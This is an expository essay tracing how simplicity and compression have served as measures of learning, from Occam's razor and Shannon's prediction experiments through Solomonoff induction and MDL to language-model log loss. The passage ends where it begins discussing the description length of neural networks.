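# Scoring learning systems by simplicity and compression: from Occam's razor to language-model loss

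## Why simplicity and compression came to stand for learning ability

Nobody has a direct measure of intelligence, in people or in machines. Researchers have often measured something narrower instead, either how short a learner's hypotheses are when written down or how far the learner can compress data, which means rewriting it in fewer bits without losing information. Statisticians, philosophers of science and computer scientists have all done this, and the practice has recently reached AI policy. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, proposed that AI developers compare their models by how well the models predict text, and base shared safety standards partly on the result. Pachocki treats predicting text and compressing it as the same task.

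Researchers need a stand-in for learning ability because they cannot directly measure how well a learned rule will do on new cases. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, uses the example of conservationists who want software to pick out the pictures from an underwater river camera that show a European seabass. They label a sample of pictures by hand, and a learning algorithm turns the sample into a rule for sorting new ones. They can count the rule's mistakes on the labelled pictures, and the share of mistakes there is called the empirical error. But they care about the true risk, which is the probability of a mistake on a picture the camera has not yet taken, and they cannot look that up. A rule that merely memorised the sample would have an empirical error of zero but be useless for sorting new pictures.

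Generalisation is correct performance on cases the learner has not seen. People have to judge it by a proxy, a quantity they can measure or maximise now in place of the one they want. Performance on labelled pictures set aside as a test is a fairly good proxy, as long as new pictures from the river are of the same kind, but it doesn't help people choose between rules that pass the test equally well.

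### Occam's razor

Many different rules always fit the same data. For example, nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, on the rule that the nth term is 2n. But the rule 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) produces the same four numbers, because the product is zero when n is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and its fifth term is 34. Multiplying the product by a constant c makes the fifth term 10 + 24c, which can be any number, so infinitely many rules fit the series exactly but give different fifth terms. More data would not single out one rule, since a longer product does the same for a longer series, so people's reason for choosing 10 must come from outside the data.

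Occam's razor is the usual name for the principle of preferring the simpler among hypotheses that fit the evidence. William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century philosopher, wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". Many medieval philosophers before him had taken from Aristotle a similar maxim, that nature does nothing in vain, according to *Ockham's Razor* (Sober, 2026). Isaac Newton repeated that maxim in the rules of reasoning he added to the *Principia* in 1713, where he told natural philosophers to admit no more causes than are true and sufficient to explain what they observe. In an unpublished manuscript, he gave as his reason that God is the author of the laws of nature. Modern versions of the razor have only a tenuous connection with Ockham, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*. Scientists now apply it to causes, equations and adjustable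 parameters as well as to entities.

In the twentieth century statisticians began to quantify simplicity. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys suggested in 1921 that simpler equations should start with higher probabilities. Jeffreys later wrote each law as a differential equation and gave it a starting probability of 2^−k, where k is the sum of the equation's order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients. Karl Popper pointed out that every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term is zero, so "the law is a line" cannot be more probable than "the law is a parabola". One repair is to count only curves with a non-zero squared term as parabolas. In 1973 Hirotugu Akaike scored a model by its fit to the data minus a penalty for each adjustable parameter. The penalty guards against overfitting. A curve with enough parameters can pass through every data point, measurement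 errors included, but such curves tend to predict new points badly.

Some people who invoke Occam's razor mean that simpler hypotheses are more often true. Kevin Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, objects that a fixed preference for simplicity cannot carry information about the world, because it favours simple theories however complicated the truth is, just as a broken thermometer shows the same temperature in all weather. Giving simple theories a high starting probability only restates the preference, and one could "explain" any other bias the same way.

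Others mean that simple hypotheses are easier to understand, test and use. They often are, but Sober points out that this has no bearing on whether a theory is true.

On a third reading, the razor is a good policy for reaching the truth or reliable predictions, even when the truth is complicated. Kelly defends a version in which people who prefer simpler theories change their minds less often on the way to the truth. Suppose two people are deciding whether a relation is a straight line or a slight curve. The one who starts with the line changes their mind at most once, when measurements become fine enough to show a bend. The one who starts with the curve must switch to the line if the data keep looking straight, or they will never reach the truth if the relation is a line. They may then have to switch back when a bend appears. Fewer changes of mind are a real advantage, but Fitzpatrick (2013)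 replies in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency* that this advantage doesn't justify confidence in the currently favoured theory's description of the world, the confidence that most scientists want from the razor.

Sterkenburg's version of the policy aims at reliable prediction. If a class of rules is so flexible that it contains a rule to match any labelling of the fish pictures, a perfect fit is no evidence that the chosen rule will predict well, because the learner would have found one whatever the pictures showed. With a rigid enough class and a large enough sample, the empirical error of every rule in the class is probably close to its true risk, so a rule that fits well can be expected to predict well. "Simple" here describes the whole class, not the length of any rule in it. Kelly had made a related point about an older theorem, which shows that choosing nearly the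 shortest rule that fits is enough for reliable learning. The theorem works because there are few short rules, and a sufficiently small set of long rules would do just as well. The mathematics therefore supports committing in advance to a small set of hypotheses, and favouring short rules is one way to do that.

Any score that counts the symbols in a hypothesis also depends on the language the hypothesis is written in. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green up to some date and blue afterwards, and "bleen" for the reverse. Someone who had only these two words would have to describe an object that stays green as grue until the date and bleen afterwards, so the ordinary hypothesis would be the longer one.

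### Predicting and compressing

The link between learning and compression came through communication theory. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon asked a subject to guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter. In one trial the subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. Shannon then replaced each correctly guessed letter with a dash and kept only the letters the subject had missed. This reduced text still contains all the information in the original, because an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses, could restore the passage by guessing along and filling in the missed letters. A better predictor leaves fewer letters to record and so compresses the text further. Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English needs only about one bit per letter when the preceding hundred or so letters are known, compared with 4.7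 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely.

In the best code, an outcome of probability p takes −log₂ p bits. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/8 takes three, and one with probability 1/1000 takes about ten. Short codes are scarce (there are only eight strings of three bits), so an efficient code assigns them to common outcomes.

Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, comes within two bits of this ideal for a whole message, given any predictor that supplies probabilities. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, work through the string AIXI, in an alphabet of just A, I and X:

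1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1 and give each letter a slice as wide as its probability. The predictor gives A a probability of 0.45, so A takes the slice from 0 to 0.45. The string begins with A, so keep that slice and discard the rest.
2. Divide the slice in the same way. After an A, the predictor gives 0.2 to another A, 0.6 to I and 0.2 to X. The part for I runs from 0.09 to 0.36. Keep it.
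3. Two more cuts, for X and the final I, leave the interval from 0.322 to 0.341. Its width, 0.019, is the product of the four probabilities, which is the probability that the predictor gave to the whole string.
4. Send enough binary digits to mark out a stretch inside that interval. Each digit halves the range, and 0101010 marks out the stretch from about 0.328 to 0.336.

The code takes seven bits, against 32 for the same four letters stored as ordinary bytes. The ideal length is −log₂ 0.019, about 5.7 bits. A receiver who has the same predictor and knows that there are four letters decodes the number by reversing the steps. The number lies in A's slice, then in I's part of that slice, and so on.

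A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. If adding a letter to a file makes the compressed version three bits longer, one can treat the compressor as having given that letter a probability of 1/8. Delétang and colleagues used this method to have gzip, a common compression program, continue a passage from Wikipedia. Gzip produced gibberish, while a large language model's continuations of the same passage read as English.

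Language models are predictors of this kind. They give a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A model's score on a text is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next. In the sentence "I really like chocolate", an example from Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, one of the terms comes from the probability of "chocolate" after "I really like". The average is called the log loss, cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Training a language model means lowering this loss, so the usual training procedure is literally a search for a better compressor. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) points out that the loss already determines the compressed size, so there is no need to run the coder to find it.

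Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss per token, and lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to guessing blindly among ten equally likely tokens. For AIXI, the log loss is about 1.43 bits per letter and the perplexity is 2.7, only slightly better than the 3 from guessing blindly among three letters.

Both figures depend on how the software splits the text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens, with an average log loss of 2.0 per token (in natural logarithms), and another splits it into 200 longer tokens, with a loss of 2.4. The second model predicts the text better, because its total loss is 480 rather than 500, but its perplexity is worse, at 11 rather than 7.4. Researchers correct for this by reporting bits per byte, the code length divided by the size of the original text, which is 0.72 for the first model and 0.69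 for the second.

### The shortest program

A code length depends on the predictor used. In the 1960s mathematicians sought a more absolute measure, one that allows any method of description a computer can carry out. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The first million even numbers take millions of digits to print, but one line of code generates them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long records. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore both a measure of simplicity and an ideal of compression. It is also incomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it for every object, however long the program runs.

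A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the definition needs a reference machine, the universal computer or programming language that we use to measure length. Kelly observes that one machine could read the single digit 0 as the instruction "add one" and need a million digits to express some very complicated function, while another did the reverse. The standard reply is that any universal machine can imitate any other with a translating program, so complexities on two machines differ by at most a fixed amount, which is the same for every object. Kelly finds this little help, because the translating program can be arbitrarily long, and for any ranking of hypotheses some machine reverses it. How much this matters depends on the amount of data. A translator of a few thousand bytes is negligible next to a billion bytes of text, but it dominates the comparison when the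 data are only 2, 4, 6, 8.

### From intelligence to a file size

Simplicity and compression scores can be applied to hypotheses, learning methods and agents, which are easily confused. A hypothesis is a fixed rule, such as the formula 2n or a trained classifier of fish pictures. A learning method takes in data and returns a hypothesis. A single short, correct hypothesis is weak evidence of how well the method learns, because the method may have been lucky or may return the same hypothesis whatever the data. An agent also acts, and its actions change what it observes next, so a score for an agent has to cover what it achieves as well as what it predicts.

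Language models fit more than one category in this scheme. A trained model with fixed parameters is in one sense a very long hypothesis about text. But Delétang and colleagues found that large models trained mainly on text also compressed images and recorded speech. The models adapted to each from the couple of thousand bytes in their context, as a learning method does. With tools and a goal, the same model becomes the core of an agent.

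Measuring any of these by file size requires a chain of assumptions, starting with the idea that intelligence shows up as good prediction. Pachocki holds a strong form of this idea. He says most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Raschka is struck by how closely log-perplexity still tracks models' perceived performance, but notes that it does not measure success at tasks. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) compared reasoning models with public parameters and equal perplexity over time, and found that their scores on a general index of ability still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models. A good deal of these models' ability evidently comes from something other than better next-token prediction, though Ivanov is unsure whether the figure carries over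 to the leading companies' unpublished models.

The step from prediction to compression is the soundest because it is a theorem. The theorem assumes that the receiver also has the predictor, so strictly the total should include the bits needed to write down the model's parameters. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) acknowledges this before setting it aside. But the parameters can take up far more space than the data. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, while the test files that Delétang and colleagues compressed were one gigabyte each.

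Measuring compression by the compressed size of a single file has two problems. First, the result depends on which file is chosen. Shannon found that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were somewhat harder to predict than ordinary literary prose. Second, the compressed size is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description of the file's contents. Gzip can do no better on a billion digits of pi than on random digits, though a program of a few lines can print them all.

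## Solomonoff's prior: weighting hypotheses by program length

Kolmogorov complexity measures one finished object, but Ray Solomonoff wanted to predict what comes next in a sequence. Scientists can write almost any data as a string of 0s and 1s, so a good rule for continuing such strings would cover most prediction problems. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), Solomonoff proposed giving every possible sequence a starting probability that depends on the lengths of the programs that print it. According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), researchers still invoke this method, now called Solomonoff induction, when they try to explain why neural networks generalise.

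### From coin flips to predictions

The reference machine in this scheme reads its input in one direction and can never erase what it has printed. Solomonoff (1986), in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, explains the construction with coin flips:

1. Flip a fair coin repeatedly and feed the machine a 1 for each head and a 0 for each tail. Some of these random inputs happen to be working programs. The chance that the input begins with one particular program of ℓ bits is 2^−ℓ, so a given 20-bit program has about one chance in a million.
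2. Take the string x observed so far and list every program that makes the machine print x, whether or not it prints more afterwards. Leave out any program that merely adds bits to a shorter one on the list. Add up 2^−ℓ over the rest. The sum, M(x), is the probability that coin flips make the machine print x.
3. To predict the next bit, work out M for x followed by 0 and for x followed by 1. The probability of a 1 is M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

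The last step is an application of Bayes' rule. Programs whose output contradicts the data drop out, and the survivors keep their relative weights.

Suppose the data are thirty 0s. The machine has a 20-bit program that prints 0 forever, and a 30-bit program that prints thirty 0s and then 1s forever. Their weights are 2^−20 and 2^−30, a ratio of 1,024 to 1. If we ignore all other programs, the next bit is a 0 with probability 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%. If a 1 arrives, that rules out the first program and leaves the second, which predicts only 1s from then on.

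The full sum includes infinitely many programs, and each program that prints a string adds to that string's weight. Some programs copy the rest of their input to the output, so every string has some weight. Others turn coin flips into biased randomness. For example, a program that reads two flips at a time and prints 0 if both are tails and 1 otherwise will print 1s three quarters of the time. The prior therefore covers chance processes as well as fixed patterns. A computable source is any process, random or not, whose probabilities a program can calculate.

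### The convergence theorem

The 1964 paper contained few rigorous results, as Solomonoff acknowledged in its abstract. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made the idea rigorous around 1970, and Solomonoff published the main theorem in 1978. The theorem bounds M's prediction error when a computable source generates the data. The error at each step is the squared difference between the probability M gives to a 1 and the true probability. If the source's shortest program on the reference machine has b bits, the expected total error over an endless sequence is at most (ln 2 / 2) × b, or about 0.35b.

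The bound follows from the coin flips, which produce the source's own program with probability 2^−b. M(x) is therefore at least 2^−b times the probability that the true source gives to x. Taking logarithms shows that the code length of x under M exceeds its code length under the true source by at most b bits, however long x is. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, states the guarantee as this limit on extra log loss. By a standard inequality, the expected extra log loss on each prediction, in natural logarithms, is at least twice the squared difference. The total extra loss is at most b ln 2 in those units, so the expected sum of squared differences is at most half of that, which is the bound.

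For a 100-bit source, the bound is about 35. A prediction that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so the expected number of predictions off by 0.5 or more is below 139, even if the sequence never ends. Over a million predictions, the expected mean squared error is below 0.000035. Solomonoff points out that in conventional statistics the total error keeps growing with the logarithm of the amount of data. Sterkenburg (2016) argues in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* that this contrast is less surprising than it looks, because one can number the computable sources 1, 2, 3 and so on, whereas ordinary statistical models allow a continuous range of parameter values.

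The theorem limits the total error but gives no explicit limit on the error of any single prediction. A source that prints a million 0s and then switches to 1s has a short program, because "a million" is short to write. After the millionth 0, M gives another 0 a probability close to 1, but the next bit is 1, so the squared error is close to 1. A total of 35 allows many such errors, and the theorem doesn't restrict when they occur. Someone watching the data cannot tell whether more errors will come, since they don't know b. If the source is not computable, they have no guarantee that even the total error is limited.

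### Why no program can compute it

The usual proof that Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable resembles Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words". That phrase seems to define the number in only twelve words.

Suppose a million-bit program could calculate the complexity of any string. Someone could put it inside a second program that goes through all strings in order of length and prints the first one with a complexity of at least a billion bits. Such a string must exist, because only finitely many programs are shorter than a billion bits and each prints at most one string. The second program needs the original million bits, plus perhaps a few thousand more for the search and for the number one billion. So a program of little more than a million bits prints a string that no program under a billion bits can print. This contradiction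 shows that the first program cannot exist. The same argument rules out longer programs, because one could replace the billion with a much larger number that still takes few bits to write.

People can still approximate a string's complexity from above by running all programs side by side for longer and longer, and lowering their estimate whenever a shorter program prints the string. The estimate eventually reaches the true value, but nobody can tell when, because some shorter programs will still be running and there is no general way to tell whether they will finish. Solomonoff notes that however long we have looked for a regularity, we might find one in another ten minutes.

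Adding the weights of the programs found so far approximates M(x) from below. Predictions are harder to approximate because each depends on the ratio of two growing sums, so the estimate can move in either direction. Sterkenburg proves that no procedure approaches the predictions steadily from below. The estimates eventually converge, but more computing may make them worse along the way.

No algorithm can compute M's predictions. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. One can build such a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. A program can do this, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never does better on it than guessing. M learns every computable sequence, so it cannot be a computable predictor, and any usable approximation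 of it must fail on some computable sequence.

### Green, grue and the choice of machine

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of reference machine can matter. For any two reference machines U and V there is a number c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c,

where K_U and K_V are the complexities on the two machines, and c is the length of the longer of the two programs that translate between them. For starting probabilities the constant becomes a factor, so M_U(x) and M_V(x) differ by a factor of at most 2^c. That can be a lot. A translator of only 100 bytes has 800 bits, and 2^800 has 241 digits.

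A small constant is enough to reverse the order of two hypotheses. In 1955 Goodman used the word "grue" to ask why a run of green emeralds should lead us to expect another green one. Suppose 0 stands for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one, and grue means green up to the thousandth emerald and blue after it. "All emeralds are green" then predicts 0s forever, and "all emeralds are grue" predicts a thousand 0s followed by 1s, so a thousand green emeralds fit both hypotheses perfectly.

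Suppose that on an ordinary machine U, the green hypothesis takes 20 bits and the grue hypothesis takes 35, because the grue program has to count to a thousand. A second machine, V, runs every program as U does but flips each output bit after the thousandth. V can print any string that U can, because U's program for the string with those bits flipped makes V print the original. On V, the 20-bit program prints a thousand 0s and then 1s, and the 35-bit program prints 0s forever, so the grue hypothesis is now 15 bits shorter than the green one.

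If these are the only two programs that matter, after a thousand green emeralds a user of U gives odds of about 33,000 to 1 that the next is green, and a user of V gives the same odds that it is blue.

U and V can each be described as the other machine with an extra step that flips the later output bits, so the extra step is no reason to prefer U. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, concludes that without a principled reason to prefer a "natural" machine to a "gruesome" one, Solomonoff's theory gives no reason to expect a green emerald.

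### More data, or a more natural machine

Defenders of the theory reply that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. In the example, the user of V makes one bad prediction. The next emerald is green, which rules out the grue program, and V then predicts green. The convergence theorem holds on both machines, with bounds of about 7 for U and 12 for V if the emeralds are always green. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even on terrible machines. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, add that people can avoid short strings by putting what they already know, perhaps all of science, before the new data.

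This is a good defense of someone who chose a machine before seeing the data. Sterkenburg shows why the order matters. If we fix two machines and then let a string grow, its complexity per bit on one machine approaches its complexity per bit on the other, but if we fix the string first, we can choose two machines that disagree about its complexity by any amount. Even if we prepend all scientific knowledge to the data, some machine reverses the prediction of the next bit. More data limits the harm from a badly chosen machine but doesn't determine which machine to use for the next prediction. Agents can fare worse because their own choices may keep them from the data that would correct them, which is a problem for the Legg–Hutter measure.

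Most people would still say that V is contrived, and in 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to turn that intuition into mathematics. He proposed that unnatural machines should be hard for other machines to imitate. In his random walk, a machine is fed random bits until they make it imitate a second machine, which is then fed random bits until it imitates a third, and so on. If the walk settled into spending a stable share of its time at each machine, those shares would rank the machines without anyone having to pick one first. Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists over all universal machines. Restricting the walk to a smaller class can help, but then someone has to choose the class. Sterkenburg quotes Müller's conclusion that "[t]here is no way to get completely rid of machine-dependence".

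Averaging over all the machines doesn't remove the dependence on the choice of machine either, because the average depends on the choice of weights. Young proved that every weighted average of Solomonoff priors is itself the Solomonoff prior of some single machine, provided that every universal machine gets some weight.

Solomonoff long thought the prior's dependence on the choice of machine was a serious flaw, but he came to accept it as the way prior knowledge enters. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he says that good predictions usually need a different universal distribution for each problem domain. A statistician can accept this, but it means giving up the hope that program length would supply one objective scale of simplicity for all hypotheses and learners.

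### Counting time as well as length

Incomputability comes from programs that may run forever, so one remedy is to charge programs for time. Levin's measure Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p), over programs p that print x,

where ℓ(p) is the length in bits and t(p) is the number of steps. Doubling the running time costs one bit. A 1,000-bit program that prints a million digits of pi in 2^40 steps shows that their Kt is at most 1,040.

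Kt is computable. Writing the string out in full gives an upper bound on Kt, and only finitely many programs are short enough to fall below it. Each needs to run only until its running time pushes its score past the bound. But the search is intractable for all but small problems. Levin's search procedure tries candidates in rounds, doubling the total time each round and giving more of it to likelier candidates. Solomonoff shows that if a solution has probability p and takes t steps to generate and test, the procedure finds it in less than 2t/p steps. Finding a 20-bit program that takes a thousand steps could therefore require about two billion steps, and each additional bit doubles that number.

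The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used the same idea for prediction. His speed prior (2002) gives less weight to slow programs, so if two programs have the same length, one that takes twice as long gets half the weight. This makes sense if whatever generates the data has limited computing power.

Neither version solves the grue problem. U and V can run the same programs in almost the same number of steps, so they still rank green and grue in opposite orders. Neth shows that computable approximations also weaken the reply that more data will bring different priors into agreement. Two Solomonoff priors almost surely come to agree, because neither gives probability zero to anything that has positive probability under the other. But a computable predictor gives probability zero to the sequence that Putnam's method builds against it, while another computable predictor may give that sequence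 a positive probability. Two such predictors can disagree forever, and may even move towards complete disagreement on the same evidence.

Proponents could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. Neth objects that this assumes more about the world than computability. The assumption seems tolerable for many purposes. If a time-limited predictor learns every sequence that takes less than a certain amount of computation, it fails only on sequences that take more, and users may not expect such data. But they are then relying on a guess about the world, which a universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

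Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard" for practical systems to approach, and Young suggests that large language models can be understood as approximations of it. Sterkenburg replies that any computable method counts as an approximation if one picks a suitable machine and time limits. We therefore learn little about how good a method is by calling it an approximation.

### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

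The convergence theorem seems to offer an argument for Occam's razor. Solomonoff's predictors favour strings with short programs and converge to the truth whenever the source is computable, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

Sterkenburg argues that this is circular. He relies on a theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter that Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the weighted averages over all "effective" sources, with weights that are also effective. Effective means that a program can approximate the values from below, which is slightly broader than computable. So favouring short programs amounts to assuming that the source is effective, and the convergence theorem proves that the predictors succeed if that assumption is true.

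The same guarantee holds for a weighted average over any countable list of sources. If the true source is on the list with weight w, the total extra log loss is at most −log₂ w bits. Swapping the weights of green and grue raises the bound for green from 20 bits to 35, but the predictions still converge. The proof works whether or not shorter hypotheses get more weight, as long as the true source has nonzero weight.

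One argument for favoring short programs is that some preference of this kind is unavoidable. The weights of infinitely many hypotheses cannot add up to more than 1, so all but finitely many must have tiny weights, and sufficiently long programs must on the whole get less weight than short ones. This is true but weak, because it still allows one very long program to have a weight of one half and doesn't settle whether "green" should rank above "grue".

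Sterkenburg himself suggested a better answer in 2016: treat computability as a limit on people rather than on nature. Any prediction method that people can design must be computable, and the log loss of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds that of any such method by at most a constant. It would then be the best anyone could do, whatever the world is like. But he rejected this proposal in his doctoral thesis, *Universal prediction* (2018), and repeated the objection in 2026. Solomonoff's predictor is not itself a method anyone can use. People can only approximate it, and to make an actual prediction they have to stop the approximation at some point. If they follow a computable rule for stopping, Putnam's argument applies to the result.

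He advises researchers to accept that every method they can run has biases that suit some data and not others, and to identify the biases of their own. Statisticians who score hypotheses by code length had already done something similar by choosing codes they could compute for the problem at hand.

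## Minimum message length and minimum description length

Solomonoff's prior is incomputable because it allows any program as a description. Statisticians give up some of that generality to get description lengths they can calculate. They choose a limited set of codes for the problem, perhaps one for each possible bias of a coin or one for each polynomial curve, and look for the shortest description those codes allow. This method misses any regularity that none of the codes can express. The shortest length is still an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out.

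Chris Wallace and David Boulton introduced the first method of this kind, minimum message length (MML), in a 1968 paper on classification. Jorma Rissanen, an information theorist at IBM, followed with minimum description length (MDL) in 1978. Grünwald writes in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that Wallace worked without knowing about Kolmogorov complexity, and that Rissanen drew on it and on Akaike's method of scoring models.

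### The two-part code

Both methods began with a message in two parts. The first part identifies a hypothesis H, and the second gives the data D in the best code for that hypothesis. The total length is

L(H) + L(D|H), where L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H),

and the best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total. A more flexible hypothesis usually fits better, which shortens the second part, but it takes more bits to state.

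Suppose a coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses, and someone wants to record the whole sequence. A code that treats the coin as fair uses one bit per toss, or 1,000 bits in total. A code for a coin with a 70% chance of heads uses about 0.51 bits for each head and 1.74 for each tail, or about 881 bits for the sequence. A reader also needs to know the 70%, which takes about 5 more bits. The total is then about 886 bits, 114 fewer than with the fair-coin code.

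For 7 heads in 10 tosses, encoding the tosses with the 70% coin takes 8.8 bits, and stating its bias takes about 1.7. The total of 10.5 is more than the 10 bits for a fair coin, so the fair coin scores better. The share of heads is the same, but over ten tosses the 70% coin saves only 1.2 bits, which is less than it takes to state the bias.

The 5 bits come from choosing a sensible precision for the coin's bias. Stating the exact number of heads, from 0 to 1,000, would take about 10 bits. But the share of heads in 1,000 tosses typically differs from the coin's true bias by one or two percentage points, so a list of 32 evenly spaced values is enough, and picking one takes 5 bits. Rounding 70% to the nearest value on the list lengthens the second part by less than one bit. With n data points, the useful spacing is proportional to 1/√n, which leaves about √n values to choose from. Picking one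 of them takes about log₂ √n, or ½ log₂ n, bits.

For a model with k parameters, the total is therefore roughly

−log₂ P(D|Ĥ) + (k/2) log₂ n,

where Ĥ is the best-fitting hypothesis. In 1978 Gideon Schwarz derived the same penalty from Bayesian statistics. His Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is usually written k ln n − 2 ln P(D|Ĥ), and dividing it by 2 ln 2 gives the formula above, so the two rank models in the same order. Akaike's penalty, in the same units, is about 1.44 bits per parameter however much data there is. With 530 heads in 1,000 tosses, the fitted coin saves 2.6 bits. Akaike's criterion then prefers the fitted coin, while the BIC stays with the fair one until there are at least 542 heads.

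The weak point is the code for hypotheses, which people must fix before they see the data. Otherwise they could let the single digit 1 stand for the sequence they observed. Grünwald adds that the code must not change with the sample size, because a new code for each size can make MDL pick a perfectly fitting rule every time. If the code stays fixed and the true source is among the candidates, two-part MDL will eventually find that source for a wide variety of models. But in small samples different codes favour different hypotheses, much as different reference machines do in Solomonoff's theory.

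Grünwald argues that preferring short descriptions is a strategy for learning from limited data and can work even when the truth is complicated. If the true curve is an exponential and the candidates are all polynomials, MDL picks a low degree when there are few points and higher degrees as more arrive, and its predictions approach the true curve.

### Two views of the prior

Every code for hypotheses implies prior probabilities for them, and the two schools disagree about what these probabilities mean. Followers of Wallace treat them as beliefs about the process that produced the data, so the shortest message states a highly probable explanation. Rissanen refused to assume that any probability distribution had produced the data. He regarded a model as a language for describing regularities, and "noise" as whatever could not be compressed using that language. In MDL, a prior is therefore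 only a tool for building a code, and a good code compresses the data almost as well as possible, whatever they turn out to be.

This difference can change which model is chosen. With 550 heads in 1,000 tosses, the two-part code takes 998 bits for the fitted coin, slightly less than the 1,000 for a fair one. An MML user who believes that 99% of coins are fair would add 6.6 bits to the message for a biased coin and almost nothing to the message for a fair one, and would therefore conclude that the coin is fair. This is better if the belief is well founded. Rissanen's approach suits problems where nobody has such a belief, or where every available model is known to be false. Grünwald's examples include spam filters, which work well with probability models that are clearly wrong about how people write.

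### One code for a whole family

Rissanen later found ways to avoid writing down the parameters. He replaced the separate codes for individual hypotheses with a single code for a whole family, such as all biased coins. The score for such a code is its regret, the number of extra bits it needs compared with the member of the family that best fits the data. *Theory as data compression* (2026) explains that the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code has the smallest possible worst-case regret.

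Two coin tosses are enough to show how it works. The coin that best fits two heads always lands heads, so it gives that outcome a probability of 1. Two tails also get 1 from their best-fitting coin. The coin that best fits one of each is fair, so heads-tails and tails-heads get 1/4 each. These four numbers add up to 2.5, so they cannot serve as probabilities together. Dividing each by 2.5 gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 1. Every outcome now costs log₂ 2.5, or about 1.3 bits, more than it would with its own best-fitting coin. In general,

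P_NML(x) = P(x | Ĥ(x)) / Σ_y P(y | Ĥ(y)),

where the sum runs over all data sets y that might have occurred. The logarithm of the sum is the regret, which is the same for all data. It measures how much the family can fit, including pure chance patterns.

Unlike the BIC, NML can give different penalties to families with the same number of parameters. Grünwald describes two laws from psychology that relate the strength of a stimulus, such as light, to how strong it seems. Stevens's law is y = ax^b and Fechner's is y = a ln(x + b), so each has two parameters. Researchers generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law, with some noise, and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law fitted better in 67% of the samples, even though all of them came from Fechner's law. NML penalizes Stevens's law more because it can fit more patterns.

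The sum is often infeasible to compute. For 60,000 pictures in ten classes, there are 10^60,000 possible sets of labels, and the sum requires finding the best-fitting network for each. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls NML intractable for deep neural networks, and *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) notes that the code is undefined for many model families.

The prequential code (short for "predictive sequential") does not require the sum. The learner predicts each item from the items before it, encodes the item in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to that item, and then learns from it. For coin tosses, a simple learner estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). It gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss, so encoding that toss takes one bit. If the first toss is a head, a second head takes 0.58 bits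 and a third takes 0.42. The receiver can make the same estimates, so the sender never has to state the coin's bias.

| Code | 7 heads in 10 tosses | 700 heads in 1,000 tosses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fair coin | 10.0 bits | 1,000.0 bits |
| Two-part | 10.5 bits | 886.3 bits |
| NML | 11.0 bits | 886.6 bits |
| Prequential | 10.4 bits | 886.1 bits |

The three codes for biased coins have similar lengths, and all are longer than the fair-coin code for ten tosses. Even the prequential code requires some arbitrary choices, namely the learner and, for most learners, the order of the data. Its length is best read as a score for a learning method, and methods that predict well after few examples get short codes.

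### How many bits are in a neural network?

Neural networks seem to conflict with Occam's razor because they often have far more parameters than training examples. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) tested whether these networks still compress data when the description includes the parameters. Alice and Bob have the same pictures, and Alice sends Bob the labels. The pictures were 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, each set sorted into ten classes. Without learning, each label takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, for a total of 199 kilobits for MNIST and 166 for CIFAR-10.

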